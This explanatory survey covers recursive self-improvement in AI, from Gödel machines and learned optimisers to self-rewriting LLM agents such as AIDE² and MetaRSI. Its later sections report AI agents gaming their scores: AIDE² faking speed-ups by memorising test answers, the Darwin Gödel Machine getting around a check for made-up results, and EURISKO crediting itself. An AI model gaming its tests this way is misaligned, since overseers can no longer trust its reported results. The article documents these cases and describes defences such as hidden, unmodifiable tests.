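*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design that removes this last restriction. The machine can change all of its software, including the part that judges changes, and it relies on proof instead of experience. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal systems can contain statements about themselves. Nobody has built a full version.

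The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One interacts with the environment and could be any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The other is a *proof searcher*, which works from axioms describing the machine's hardware, its own initial code, the possible environments and the goal, usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The searcher does the following:

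1. It generates a candidate program that would rewrite some or all of the machine's software.
2. It looks for a proof that running the candidate now has higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is and continuing to search.
3. If it finds a proof, the machine runs the candidate. The new software may include a different proof searcher or none at all.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem concerns step 2. It states that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, meaning that making it now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative.

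The proof takes only a few lines, because the value of continuing to search already includes the chance of finding a better rewrite. Suppose the machine's expected total reward is 100 if it never changes, and a candidate rewrite would raise this to 130. Beating 100 isn't enough to justify the rewrite. If further search would probably find a rewrite that raises the total to 150, after subtracting any reward lost to searching, then the expected reward from continuing is nearly 150, and the machine can't prove that 130 is better unless its axioms are wrong. For the same reason, a proof has to account for how the rewrite affects all later rewrites. Schmidhuber therefore says that learning, learning to learn and all higher levels collapse into one.

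A rewrite is "globally optimal" only relative to the chosen goal, the axioms, the available time and memory, and the alternatives that the current searcher could find. The theorem also covers only the rewrites the machine makes, so it holds even for a machine that never finds a proof and runs its original software forever.

### Why useful proofs are hard to find

Some useful rewrites have no proof at all. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine must ignore a rewrite if it can't prove that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much with such a rewrite either. But people often adopt methods on experimental evidence alone. PPO, for example, became popular because it worked well, without a proof that it would beat the alternatives.

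A related problem affects rewrites of the proof searcher. The machine can't justify handing over to a successor that reasons the same way by proving that everything the successor proves will be true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) finds that guarantees of reliable progress fail in an unbounded setting but can hold if designers limit the proposals and how the system evaluates them.

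Even when a proof exists, finding it may take too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of the time equal to its probability. If there are ten instructions to choose from, a program of 15 instructions has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. If it needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search may take around 10¹⁸ steps, or about 32 years at a billion steps per second. Each further instruction multiplies the search time by ten. Schmidhuber proves that the method has the best possible order of complexity, meaning its running time grows no faster with the difficulty of the proof than that of the best proof-writing program. This result ignores constant factors such as the 10¹⁵ here.

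Some rewrites should be easy to justify. Schmidhuber's example doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, which is clearly worth the moment it takes if the machine will run for a long time. The machine only has to show which utility is higher, not calculate either one exactly. The optimality theorem also holds for any initial proof searcher, so designers could start with a much better theorem prover.

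A better prover still can't supply missing facts about the world, which seems to be the most serious obstacle for learning algorithms. Nobody could have proved in advance that DiscoRL's rule would beat the hand-designed ones on Atari, because that depends on how large neural networks learn from those games. Schmidhuber's answer is to add axioms about probability and prove statements about expected reward. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the proofs then depend on assumed probabilities, so their conclusions about the world are no more reliable than ordinary statistics.

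Later systems have mostly replaced proof with evidence. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that accepts a change only if it passes a statistical test, and that divides a fixed allowance for mistakes among all the changes in a run. A smaller allowance lets through fewer bad changes but rejects more good ones or requires more testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine also tests its edits by experiment and, according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), keeps an archive of varied agents to build on.

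### Giving more time to what works

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, tried to remove the hand-written outer optimiser without relying on proofs, by using neural networks that change all their own weights. A network layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs has 1,024 weights, so having the network output a separate change for each would be impractical. Instead, it outputs two short lists of numbers and multiplies every number in one by every number in the other to get the weight changes. For example, the lists (1, 2) and (3, −1) give the four changes 3, −1, 6 and −2. The network also controls how large the changes are.

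Their method, *fitness-monotonic execution*, starts with one random network and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a network from the store, strongly favouring those with a high average reward.
2. Run it for 1,000 steps, during which it acts in the environment and changes its own weights.
3. Add the changed network to the store.

Randomness in the actions and the environment makes the copies develop differently. No gradient or other hand-written rule adjusts the weights to increase reward, so improvement has to come from the networks' changes to themselves and from giving the better networks more computing time. The success-story algorithm, by contrast, follows a single history of edits, which makes it harder to run in parallel.

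Kirsch and Schmidhuber compared this with hill climbing, which replaces the networks' own changes with random noise. On a bandit problem with two slot machines, one always paying 1 and the other always 0, their method learned to choose the paying machine after about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection. Hill climbing did equally well. On Cartpole, where an agent moves a cart to balance a pole, the self-modifying networks improved faster than hill climbing and learned to keep the pole up for about 100 steps. In a third test, the two slot machines swapped payouts at random times. Networks that received the reward as an input learned to switch machines, while those without it did not.

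Kirsch and Schmidhuber take the Cartpole result as a sign that selection favoured better ways of self-modifying as well as better policies, but the networks' changes may instead have suited the task better than random noise from the beginning. One could test this by giving early and late networks a new task on which they start equally bad and seeing which improve faster. As with RL², nobody can separate the learning method from the network, so a swap test would be harder than for a learned optimiser.

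The method also keeps some human design, since people chose the network's structure, the form of its weight changes and the way the store favours high scores. Kirsch and Schmidhuber describe their experiments as minimal and leave open whether the selection procedure is itself a simple outer optimiser. The selection procedure does the same job as the success-story algorithm, since both decide which changes survive and the learner cannot change either.

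### Does full recursion need new hardware?

In the 2026 note, Schmidhuber reserves "true" recursive self-improvement for systems that can change their own learning algorithm in any computable way and keep only the useful changes. This standard excludes systems that only tune a few settings, and it would also exclude DiscoRL.

Schmidhuber writes that self-improvement in software has become practical. Wen's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) supports a weaker claim. It finds that systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that no study establishes that the process reliably accelerates.

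In Schmidhuber's view, full recursion will also require hardware that improves itself in the physical world. The Gödel machine paper already allowed for this, giving the example of a machine with a 100-year lifetime that spends ten years building faster hardware. If the machine received no reward during those ten years, the new hardware would have to raise its rate of reward by at least 11% to make up for the loss.

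Hardware matters because once a program is close to the fastest possible for its task on a given computer, further rewrites gain little, as with the compiler that compiles itself. Better hardware raises that speed limit, but it also speeds up a search that never changes, such as DiscoRL's, so faster progress on new machines wouldn't by itself be an improver gain.

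## Learned optimisers used to train learned optimisers

A Google team tried something similar to Schmidhuber's systems on a far larger scale, using learned optimisers, which are neural networks that replace Adam. An optimiser has to train a learned optimiser's weights in the outer loop, and the learned optimiser can itself do this without modification.

In these experiments, evolution strategies usually still estimated the slopes, and the learned optimiser only turned them into changes to the meta-parameters.

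### A finished optimiser trains a new one

*Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (Metz, Maheswaranathan et al., 2020) trained an optimiser on about 6,000 small machine-learning tasks, including image classification and language modelling. This took around 5,000 CPU-years. On 100 held-out tasks, the optimiser's average normalised loss was 0.113, compared with 0.152 for Adam with a learning rate tuned separately for each task. A hand-designed optimiser with the best of 1,000 settings for each task did better than both, at 0.043.

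The team then froze the optimiser and used it to train new ones of the same design, starting from random weights. They also trained new optimisers with Adam at two learning rates, their usual 0.00003 and 0.001, which worked best in short runs. For the first 10,000 outer updates, the frozen optimiser did about as well as Adam. After that, the optimisers it was training got worse. The team had trained the frozen optimiser on tasks of up to 10,000 steps, and Metz and colleagues suspect that it needed training on longer ones.

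This is close to a swap test, since the frozen optimiser and Adam had the same job and the same number of updates. The frozen optimiser beat Adam on ordinary tasks but only tied with it at training optimisers, so it showed a capability gain without an improver gain. It also made no progress until the team limited every slope to between −0.1 and 0.1, the same limit they used for Adam.

The tie is still impressive, because none of the 6,000 tasks resembled training an optimiser. Metz and colleagues compare the result to the first time a compiler compiles itself. A compiler that can do this is complete enough to handle its own code, but it isn't necessarily faster than the one it replaces.

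### Ten random optimisers train one another

A few months later, the team removed Adam from the process altogether. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, started with ten optimisers that had random weights and let them train one another in three nested loops:

1. In the inner loop, an optimiser trains a model on an ordinary task, such as classifying images.
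2. In the middle loop, an optimiser from the population adjusts the first one's weights according to how well its models learn.
3. In the outer loop, a selection procedure compares two random members of the population on 100 tasks about every three hours. It keeps the better one's weights and also keeps the optimiser that was training it. Half the time, it then picks a different trainer at random.

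A good trainer can spread through the population because the optimisers it trains tend to win. People wrote the selection procedure and it never changes, as in Kirsch and Schmidhuber's fitness-monotonic execution.

The run lasted ten days on a cluster of 500,000 CPU cores. At first the optimisers learned slowly or diverged, since their trainers were random too. After several days they matched Adam with one fixed learning rate for all tasks. Progress then sped up because better optimisers were doing the training. On the kinds of task they had trained on, the final optimisers outperformed Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task.

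Ten days on 500,000 cores is almost 14,000 core-years. Training the 2020 optimiser with Adam took about 5,000 CPU-years, and that optimiser also beat Adam with a tuned learning rate. The two experiments differ in other ways, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of the efficiency of self-training. But there is no sign that self-training took less compute to reach that level.

### Compounding or catching up?

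Metz and colleagues describe the acceleration as a positive feedback loop. That seems right, but such a loop can also produce gains that eventually level off.

As an invented example, suppose an optimiser's quality runs from 0 to 1, and a trainer of quality t closes a fraction t/2 of the remaining gap to 1 in each round. When an optimiser trains itself, t is its own current quality. The table compares this case with an optimiser whose trainer stays at 0.5, as a hand-designed method would.

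| Rounds | Self-trained | Trained by a fixed optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The self-trained optimiser starts slowly and speeds up, gaining 0.08, 0.28 and 0.46 over the first three groups of four rounds, then only 0.15 over the last four. By round 16 it is almost twice as good a trainer as the fixed optimiser, but there is almost nothing left to improve.

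The ceiling at 1 is an assumption, and nobody knows how far real optimisers are from their own ceilings. The early rounds would look much the same without a ceiling, so we can't tell from the acceleration in the 2021 run whether the gains would have continued. Part of the acceleration also comes from starting with a random trainer, which almost any change would improve.

The paper doesn't report a longer run, or a swap test in which optimisers from day five, optimisers from day ten and Adam each trained the same new optimisers. Both would have helped. The evidence better supports the reading that the optimisers started out performing badly and improved to roughly the level that Adam-trained optimisers had already reached. In their next attempt, the team tried to continue from a much better optimiser and mostly failed, which supports this reading.

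### VeLO and the limits of its training

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained a general-purpose optimiser for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 accelerators. This took 4,000 TPU-months in total, which *Celo2* puts at roughly ten times the computing used to train GPT-3. VeLO, which had no settings to tune, trained models faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 tasks in a benchmark, and over four times faster on about half of them.

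In an appendix, the team describes using VeLO to train other optimisers. In the smaller experiments, they compared VeLO with Adam at a tuned learning rate.

| What VeLO trained | Result |
|---|---|
| Small optimisers for one task, with slopes from evolution strategies | Matched or beat Adam in two of three cases; diverged in the third |
| Small optimisers for one task, with meta-gradients | Matched or beat Adam in all five cases, but less stably |
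| A small optimiser for four image datasets | Matched Adam |
| An optimiser of VeLO's own design for the same datasets | Fell behind Adam |
| An optimiser of VeLO's own design for the full range of tasks | Diverged after about 500 updates |
| An optimiser of the 2020 design for the full range of tasks | Kept improving over three days |

Metz and colleagues conclude that self-improving optimisers are "currently out of reach". They also write that the optimisers from their 2020 and 2021 experiments weren't reliable enough to take over meta-training entirely.

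Their explanation is that training an optimiser is too different from the tasks VeLO had learned. A small change to an optimiser's weights can make a whole training run diverge, so the slopes are erratic, and evolution strategies add more noise. In the smaller experiment with VeLO's design, training became much more stable when the team averaged the slopes over four times as many tasks. VeLO's design may also be harder to train, because one of its networks generates the weights of another, and few of VeLO's training tasks had that structure. This would explain why VeLO could keep improving an optimiser of the older design. The full-scale experiments were too expensive to repeat carefully, so these causes are plausible but not established.

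VeLO's training included some tasks in which the model to be trained was itself a learned optimiser. The obvious remedy is to add more of these tasks at a realistic size, but the compute required rises quickly. The full-scale experiment used 20,480 tasks for each outer update, so training one new optimiser for 10,000 updates would take about 205 million training runs and give VeLO a single training example. Small versions need far less compute, but VeLO could already handle most of them.

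### An evolution strategy in its own outer loop

The other part of the outer loop, the score-based search, can also be learned. After scoring its random candidates, an evolution strategy can move the centre of its search towards a weighted average of them. Hand-written versions use a fixed rule for the weights, such as equal weight for the better half and none for the rest. *Discovering Evolution Strategies via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (Lange, Schaul and colleagues, 2022) replaced this rule with a network of fewer than 500 parameters, which sets the weights using the candidates' scores and ranks, and also adjusts the step sizes.

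They used CMA-ES, an established hand-written evolution strategy, as the outer loop to train the network on a few mathematical test functions with at most ten inputs. The learned strategy then outperformed hand-written ones on most of the simulated robot tasks they tried, where it had to adjust thousands of parameters.

Next, they started again with random weights and had the strategy search for better versions of itself:

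1. The current strategy samples candidate versions of itself.
2. Each candidate tries to optimise the test functions and receives a score.
3. The current strategy uses the scores to move the centre of the search.
4. If a candidate beats the best score so far, it becomes the current strategy, and the search continues around it with the original spread.

Lange and colleagues compared three outer loops, averaging over five runs.

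| Outer loop | Progress on the test functions | Resulting strategy on robot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | Slower | Worked well |
| A finished learned strategy, held fixed | Fastest | Did not transfer |
| The strategy that replaces itself | Slower | Worked well |

The finished strategy found high-scoring successors faster than the hand-written method that had produced it, which is an improver gain when judged by the training score. But the successors failed on the robot tasks, so the gain disappears in a swap test that uses independent tasks. A faster search may just overfit sooner, in which case stopping earlier might have helped.

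Lange and colleagues suggest that the self-replacing strategy avoided overfitting because it had to do well on the test functions and also keep improving itself. Step 4, which people wrote, may also have helped. It keeps the best candidate, which accounts for nearly all the improvement at the start, when the strategy is random. Running the same procedure with a strategy that stays random would show how much the self-replacement adds. The experiment shows that a strategy can improve itself from a random start to a useful level, but it gives no evidence of continued gains beyond what CMA-ES achieves.

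### Cheaper optimisers in 2026

Learned optimisers now take much less compute to train. *Celo2* needed 4.5 GPU-hours of training on four image-classification tasks with 8 × 8-pixel images. When used to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, it beat both VeLO and a tuned AdamW, a common variant of Adam. On a smaller language model, it matched Muon, a newer hand-designed optimiser.

Much of this progress came from reducing what the network has to learn. Celo2 learns the direction of each update, and the user sets the overall step size. It also uses a technique from Muon to even out the strength of an update across different directions, and it uses AdamW for some parameters.

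Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) introduced ELO in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* to address short training windows. ELO often restarts from the point of lowest loss in an earlier run, so the optimiser is trained more on the later stages, where it tends to fail. The optimiser is first trained to imitate a hand-designed one, then gradually switched to reducing the loss directly. With less than 7 GPU-hours of training, their improved version of Celo2 beat Muon on language models of 30 million and 124 million parameters, but lost to it at 1.3 billion.

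The rankings change with the tasks. In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026) trained an optimiser in 0.87 GPU-hours and compared it with others on 12 small tasks. The table gives average improvements over Adam at its default settings.

| Optimiser | Improvement over default Adam |
|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues' optimiser | 5.3% |
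| VeLO | 4.5% |
| Adam, tuned for each task | 2.9% |
| μLO, another learned optimiser | 0.4% |
| Celo2 | −6.0% |

Celo2's poor result may be partly due to its learning rate. Its designers tried seven learning rates on most tasks, while Choi and colleagues used a recommended configuration. The optimiser that Choi and colleagues developed updated only part of each language model, and Adam updated the rest. On a model with 110 million parameters, their optimiser only matched Adam.

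Learned optimisers can now beat good hand-designed ones in some settings, but they haven't replaced hand-designed ones for training learned optimisers. Huang and colleagues used AdamW in the outer loop and either AdamW or Muon as the expert to imitate. Testing a learned optimiser in the outer loop would be practical, because training Celo2 once with AdamW there and once with a finished Celo2 would take about 9 GPU-hours, or about 90 for ten repetitions. The finished Celo2 might become unstable, though, because each run lasts 100,000 outer updates, twice as long as Celo2's longest image-classification test.

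### What carries over to reinforcement learning

DiscoRL's rule is harder to use in its own outer loop, because it produces targets and the outer loop needs gradients. A learned optimiser can work with gradients from any source. DiscoRL uses Adam to adjust its meta-network, so a learned optimiser could replace Adam there without changing the rest of the search.

It is uncertain whether a learned optimiser would train a meta-network well. VeLO was not trained on reinforcement learning tasks. When it replaced Adam in PPO on the Ant task, the robot learned to walk but earned a much lower reward. When it replaced Adam in an evolution strategy, the robot learned only to stand still. Celo2 did better, matching a tuned AdamW on Atari games with PPO, where VeLO stagnated. Celo2 was trained only on tiny images, so a learned optimiser can sometimes handle reinforcement learning without having been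 trained on it. But in all these tests the optimiser trained an agent, which is a different task from training a meta-network.

VeLO's main difficulty probably applies to Disco57 too. A rule learned from Atari games has been optimised to train game-playing agents, not other rules. Even if someone solved the problem of targets, using Disco57 in its own outer loop would be unlike any task in its search. Its Atari score is weak evidence of how well it would do there, just as VeLO's speed on ordinary models didn't predict its results on other optimisers.

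Lange and colleagues' strategy transfers most directly to reinforcement learning, because it needs only scores. It can train a robot's policy, or it can search for a better update rule, as hand-written strategies did for Learned Policy Optimisation and OPEN. The fixed strategy's successors failed on robot tasks, which is therefore a warning for reinforcement learning as well.

### A recursive updater that nobody has run

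Zou and Donz (2026), in *MMLA-RSI*, give a detailed design for an updater that helps to produce its own successor. The updater consists of three short formulas, which set the step size, the limit on large slopes, and how much past slopes count. Each generation works as follows:

1. A language model proposes a new updater.
2. The system tests the proposal by using it to train other learners on development tasks.
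3. The current updater adjusts a small trainable part of the language model, following a policy gradient based on the test result. The model then makes its next proposal.
4. After a set number of proposals, the best candidate competes with the current updater on fresh tasks. If it wins by a required margin, it takes over step 3.

Step 3 is reinforcement learning, so a better updater would directly improve the search for further updaters. The trainable part of the language model returns to its starting state in each generation, so any improvement in the search must come from the new updater rather than from what the model learned earlier.

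Zou and Donz count a sequence as recursive only if it contains at least two accepted successors and the first helped to produce the second. They propose comparing the evolving updater with the original one and with an outside search method, using the same total resources. This comparison would test for an improver gain, which a recursive sequence doesn't guarantee. An updater could win in step 4 and still be worse at training the language model in step 3, much as VeLO was good at training ordinary models but poor at training optimisers.

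The design also limits how many updaters can be accepted. The error on the fresh tasks lies between 0 and 1, and every accepted updater must lower it by at least the required margin. If the first updater has an error of 0.4 and the margin is 0.05, there can be at most eight successors, provided the statistical tests are right. Further progress would need harder tasks or a smaller margin.

Zou and Donz ran no new experiments, and the recursive sequence remains untested. They report earlier results for parts of the system, all with a fixed updater. In one experiment, a language model tried to choose the best of four programs, and learning from feedback cut its expected error from 54% to 29%. A simple rule that picked the program with the best results on the examples had an error below 1%. In another experiment, the model predicted the outcomes of software tests, and keeping what it had learned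 from feedback made its predictions worse.

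## Agents that revise their own improvement procedure

Zou and Donz's recursive updater remains a design, but several groups have run language-model agents that rewrite their own code or instructions. These agents fix software, answer science questions or control a simulated robot, and none discovers reinforcement learning rules. Two of the experiments are still relevant to whether improvement compounds. They gave an old and a revised improver the same starting point and budget and measured which one produced more improvement, a comparison nobody has made for DiscoRL.

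### A fixed model with editable surroundings

An agent of this kind is a language model with a program around it, called the *harness*. The harness contains the model's instructions, memory and tools, and the code that determines what happens next. In most experiments the harness changes while the model's weights stay fixed. The system keeps a population of programs, called an archive, as some earlier searches did, but here the language model rewrites the agent's own harness, using a record of the agent's failures. The system then scores each changed agent on tasks that a program can check.

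A coding agent can write such changes for itself because its harness is a program. Becoming a better programmer might therefore make it better at improving itself, but this needs testing, because fixing a known bug differs from predicting which change to an agent will help it on future tasks.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes the forerunner of agents that revise their own improvement procedure. In this system, coding agents from an archive modify themselves to produce new ones. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the test tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent.

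Its designers also ran a version in which the original agent made every change. The scores rose less, which is some evidence of an improver gain, meaning that the better programmers also made better changes. However, the two runs soon had different archives, so the later agents and the original were no longer working from the same material. The rules for choosing and keeping agents stayed the same throughout.

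### AIDE²: eight days of rewriting

In July 2026 the start-up Weco AI published what it called the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement. Its system, AIDE², has an inner agent that does research tasks and an outer agent that rewrites the inner one's code. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), the outer agent took 100 steps in eight days without human help. About 90% of its changes were rejected, and the run produced seven successive versions. The resulting agent beat a harness that human experts had tuned for two years.

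Eight days is about a ninetieth of two years, but this compares calendar time, not computing power or hours of work. The agent's results on tasks it hadn't seen are more informative. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a survey for general readers on a Chinese technology site, reports that the agent improved on these too, so the outer agent did more than fit the code to its own test tasks.

Weco claims less than its headline suggests, placing AIDE² at Level 1 of its own scale of recursive self-improvement. The blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, notes that Levels 2 and 3 remain unproven. The results show that the inner agent became more capable but, as 虎嗅网 points out, not that it became better at improving another version. Establishing that would require a swap test in which the seventh version replaces the outer agent.

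Another problem with AIDE², according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, was false speed-ups. These are a form of *reward hacking*, which means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. For example, an agent told to speed up a program could store the answers to the test inputs, so that the program finishes almost instantly on those inputs but is no faster on any others.

*Welcome to July 15, 2026* (The Innermost Loop, 2026) reports that the inner agent's rate of reward hacking fell from 63% to 34% over the run. The newsletter attributes the fall to the outer loop, which scored each version on a hidden measure that the inner agent couldn't manipulate. Cheating on the visible score didn't raise a version's hidden score, so selection favoured versions that cheated less. At a rate of 34%, many results still need checking before anyone relies on them.

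Restricting the agent's access can work better. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Weco's chief executive described a run in which a loosely designed interface leaked the test data to the agent in 13 ways. A stricter interface reduced reward hacking to zero.

### MetaRSI: two improvers, one starting point

*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that AIDE² lacks. Tan and colleagues find that the procedure that makes the improvements is almost always a fixed program, although a few earlier systems, such as Hyperagents, optimise several components at once.

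Their system, MetaRSI-v1, has three levels:

- At the bottom, three tools change the system. One writes training examples based on the system's own attempts, one edits the harness, and one trains the model.
- A scheduler decides which tool to use next. It can also rewrite the instructions that each tool follows when it looks for problems and proposes changes.
- After each round, a top-level agent reviews what worked and rewrites the scheduler's instructions, such as when to stop or how much to spend before training.

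The same language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, fills every role, so no stronger model acts as a teacher. Ordinary code accepts or rejects each change, and no level can edit that code or the final tests.

Tan and colleagues measured progress on two sets of programming and computer tasks, a set of hard science questions, and problems from a mathematics competition. The first round raised the average score by 10.9 points, from 40.0 to 50.9. Using the three tools in a fixed order chosen by people raised it by 7.3 points, so the scheduling contributed to the gain.

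Next, the swap test started both improvers from the system that the first round had produced, with the same budget. The original improver added 4.9 points, and the version revised by the top-level agent added 7.2. The 2.3-point difference is an improver gain. The revised version was ahead on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

The two paths then continued for three more rounds. The combined figures for rounds 3 and 4 follow from the published totals.

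| Points added | Without revisions to the scheduler | With revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Round 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Rounds 3 and 4 together | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Round 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Total | 20.7 | 26.2 |

The revised improver stayed ahead, but its gains shrank too. In the fifth round, it added less than a fifth of what it had added in the second. Even its final scores averaged only about 66 out of 100, so they weren't close to the maximum.

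Tan and colleagues explain the decline by calling their system an amplifier, because its tools bring out and rearrange abilities the model already has. If the model lacks a piece of knowledge, it can't write reliable training examples that contain it, and having the same model check them doesn't help. Missing knowledge has to come from outside sources, such as documents, experiments or people. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't add such a source to see whether the gains recover.

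The paper describes the widening gap between the two paths as compounding, but one lasting improvement to the improver would produce almost the same totals. In round 2, the revised improver added 1.47 times as much as the original. The original path gained 9.8 points over rounds 2 to 5, so an improver that stayed 1.47 times as effective would have gained 14.4. The revised path gained 15.3, so the later revisions may have contributed little. This calculation is rough because the two paths were improving different systems after round 2. A new swap test after each round would show whether the improver kept getting better.

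#### How reliable is the difference?

The published figures agree with one another, and each is an average over five independent runs. The main comparison is also well controlled, since both improvers had the same starting system, budget and hidden tests. However, the differences are small, and the discussion of the result includes no error bars or scores for individual runs. The 3.3-point advantage on the mathematics test amounts to two problems out of 60, and the 1.6-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.1 to about one and a half tasks out of 89.

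The standard error of the 2.3-point average advantage would be roughly 1.4 points if the final tests used every task in the four benchmarks and chance played the largest possible part in each answer. The true standard error could be smaller, because a model solves some tasks every time and never solves others. It could also be larger, because two runs of the same improver can produce quite different systems.

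Both improvers had equal budgets in the comparison between 7.2 and 4.9, but those budgets exclude the resources used to revise the improver, which MetaRSI-v1 accounts for separately. Giving the original improver that extra budget would show whether revising it was a better use of the resources. Both improvers also worked with one model on the same four benchmarks, so the revised one might have no advantage with other models or benchmarks.

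Tan and colleagues also ran three rounds on six stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, whose weights they couldn't change. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the models gained an average of 7.3 points in the first round, 2.8 in the second and 1.2 in the third. Their final average was 91.3, so the gains probably shrank partly because the models had little room left to improve. These runs had no parallel path with the original improver, so they add evidence only of capability gains.

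### A rewritten method for a robot arm

Yang and Xu (November 2026) reported each run separately in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, and the runs varied a lot. They used a fixed language model to control a simulated arm that rearranges objects on a table. Only the text the model read could change, and it consisted of general rules and of facts the robot had measured. The model had 14 requests per task and could order several movements in each.

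The system improved at two levels. At the lower level, a language model called the proposer read records of failed tasks and rewrote the rules and facts. The system kept the new text if, compared with the old text, it passed at least three more of 72 validation attempts and caused no more unsafe contact with the table. At the upper level, the system could rewrite the *method*, a short text with instructions for the proposer on how to analyse failures and write rules.

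The lower level worked well. With the starting text, the robot succeeded in 42 of 99 attempts at held-out tasks, and each of five improvement runs added between 18 and 42 successes. The agents mostly learned to command more movements in each request. Improvements of this kind soon run out, and most of the gain came with the first one or two accepted changes. The gains also depended on the language model, since a different model did worse with one of the improved texts than with the starting text.

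The upper level worked less well. The first three rewrites of the method were full of tips for this particular arm, which belonged in the rules, and the system rejected all three. Yang and Xu then required the method to apply to any robot. The system accepted one of the next three rewrites, and it led to 112 successes in 144 attempts, compared with 83 for the original method. But the original, with almost the same wording, had reached 117 in the earlier round, so the 83 may have been bad luck.

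To find out, Yang and Xu ran each method three more times from the starting text and tested the results on two held-out sets. The table shows the successes out of 99 for each run.

| | Original method | Rewritten method |
|---|---|---|
| First held-out set | 42, 82, 42 | 79, 84, 66 |
| Second held-out set | 33, 72, 33 | 81, 75, 58 |

The rewritten method was ahead by 63 successes on the first set and 76 on the second. But each method has only three results, one per run, because the attempts within a run all depend on the text that the run produced. Two of the original method's three runs produced no accepted change. If each attempt were a separate piece of evidence, the leads would be far too large to be chance.

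There are 20 ways to assign six results to two methods, three to each. On the first set, three of the 20 give the rewritten method a total at least as high as its actual 229. If the methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable to the rewritten method would therefore occur 15% of the time. On the second set, the probability is two in 20, or 10%. With only three runs per method, it could not have been below 5%, even if every run of the rewritten method had beaten every run of the other.

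MetaRSI compared the original and revised improvers by averaging five runs of each. If the two improvers were equally good, there would be only a 1 in 252 chance that all five revised runs would beat all five original runs. Checking whether this happened requires the individual scores, because the averages don't show whether the two sets of runs overlapped.

The rewritten method also failed a safety test that Yang and Xu had set in advance. Its agents touched the table in two held-out attempts, while the original method's agents never did. In every unsafe held-out attempt in the study, the same part of the gripper made contact. This part sits 12 millimetres below the point whose position the robot's tools report, so the agent could not measure how close the part was to the table. Two contacts are too few to establish that the rewritten method is less safe, especially since its agents completed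 more movements. But the case shows how a loop can improve its score while encountering a danger that its measurements don't cover.

### What the 2026 surveys conclude

The surveys of 2026 agree that agents can make lasting improvements to themselves, but are much more cautious about whether agents get better at making improvements. 虎嗅网 finds that systems can already keep useful changes and run the whole improvement cycle within set limits, but that there isn't enough public evidence that new versions are better at producing the next improvement. MetaRSI's swap test may provide such evidence, at least for one step.

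Wen's survey found no reliable acceleration, and it identifies the main constraints as the quality of feedback, interactions between updates and the lack of independent validation. Liu and colleagues add that failures are hard to diagnose because they may come from the model, its memory, its tools or the way these work together. An improver can therefore easily change the wrong part, and later rounds then build on the mistake.

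GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on OpenAI's internal index of self-improvement, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5. The index covers work such as finding faults in research systems and running machine-learning experiments. 虎嗅网 notes that it measures the ability to take part in AI development, not whether each new model speeds up the development of the next.

MetaRSI's gains may have fallen because later points are harder to win, so the decline does not prove that acceleration is impossible. Models of research as a whole are needed to judge whether better improvers can outpace any such increase in difficulty.

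### Tests that the agent can't change

A self-improvement loop can only select for what its test measures. In the 1980s, for example, Lenat's EURISKO rated its rules by how useful they had been, and one rule earned nearly the highest rating by adding its own name to the credits for other rules' discoveries. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine similarly found a way around a check for made-up results.

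An improvement loop can make an agent worse even if the agent doesn't cheat. Yang and Xu also tested a simpler system that kept every new set of lessons without validating it. In the third round, its success rate kept rising on the training tasks but halved on held-out tasks. The lessons had started to name particular training tasks and include numbers from particular scenes. After four rounds, the robot succeeded in 24 of 99 held-out attempts, compared with 42 before the first round.

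Telling an agent in its prompt not to cheat is a weak safeguard, and 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 judges hidden tests and private scoring more effective. Both MetaRSI and the robot study put their final tests and acceptance rules out of reach of every level, including the level that rewrites the improver. Otherwise an improver could appear to get better just by making the test easier.

This requirement limits where such loops can run. In 69% of the 45 systems that Tan and colleagues surveyed, the loop relies on tasks whose answers a machine can check for free, such as passing software tests or answering multiple-choice questions. Fields like law and history have few closed loops, even though language models contain a good deal of knowledge about them.

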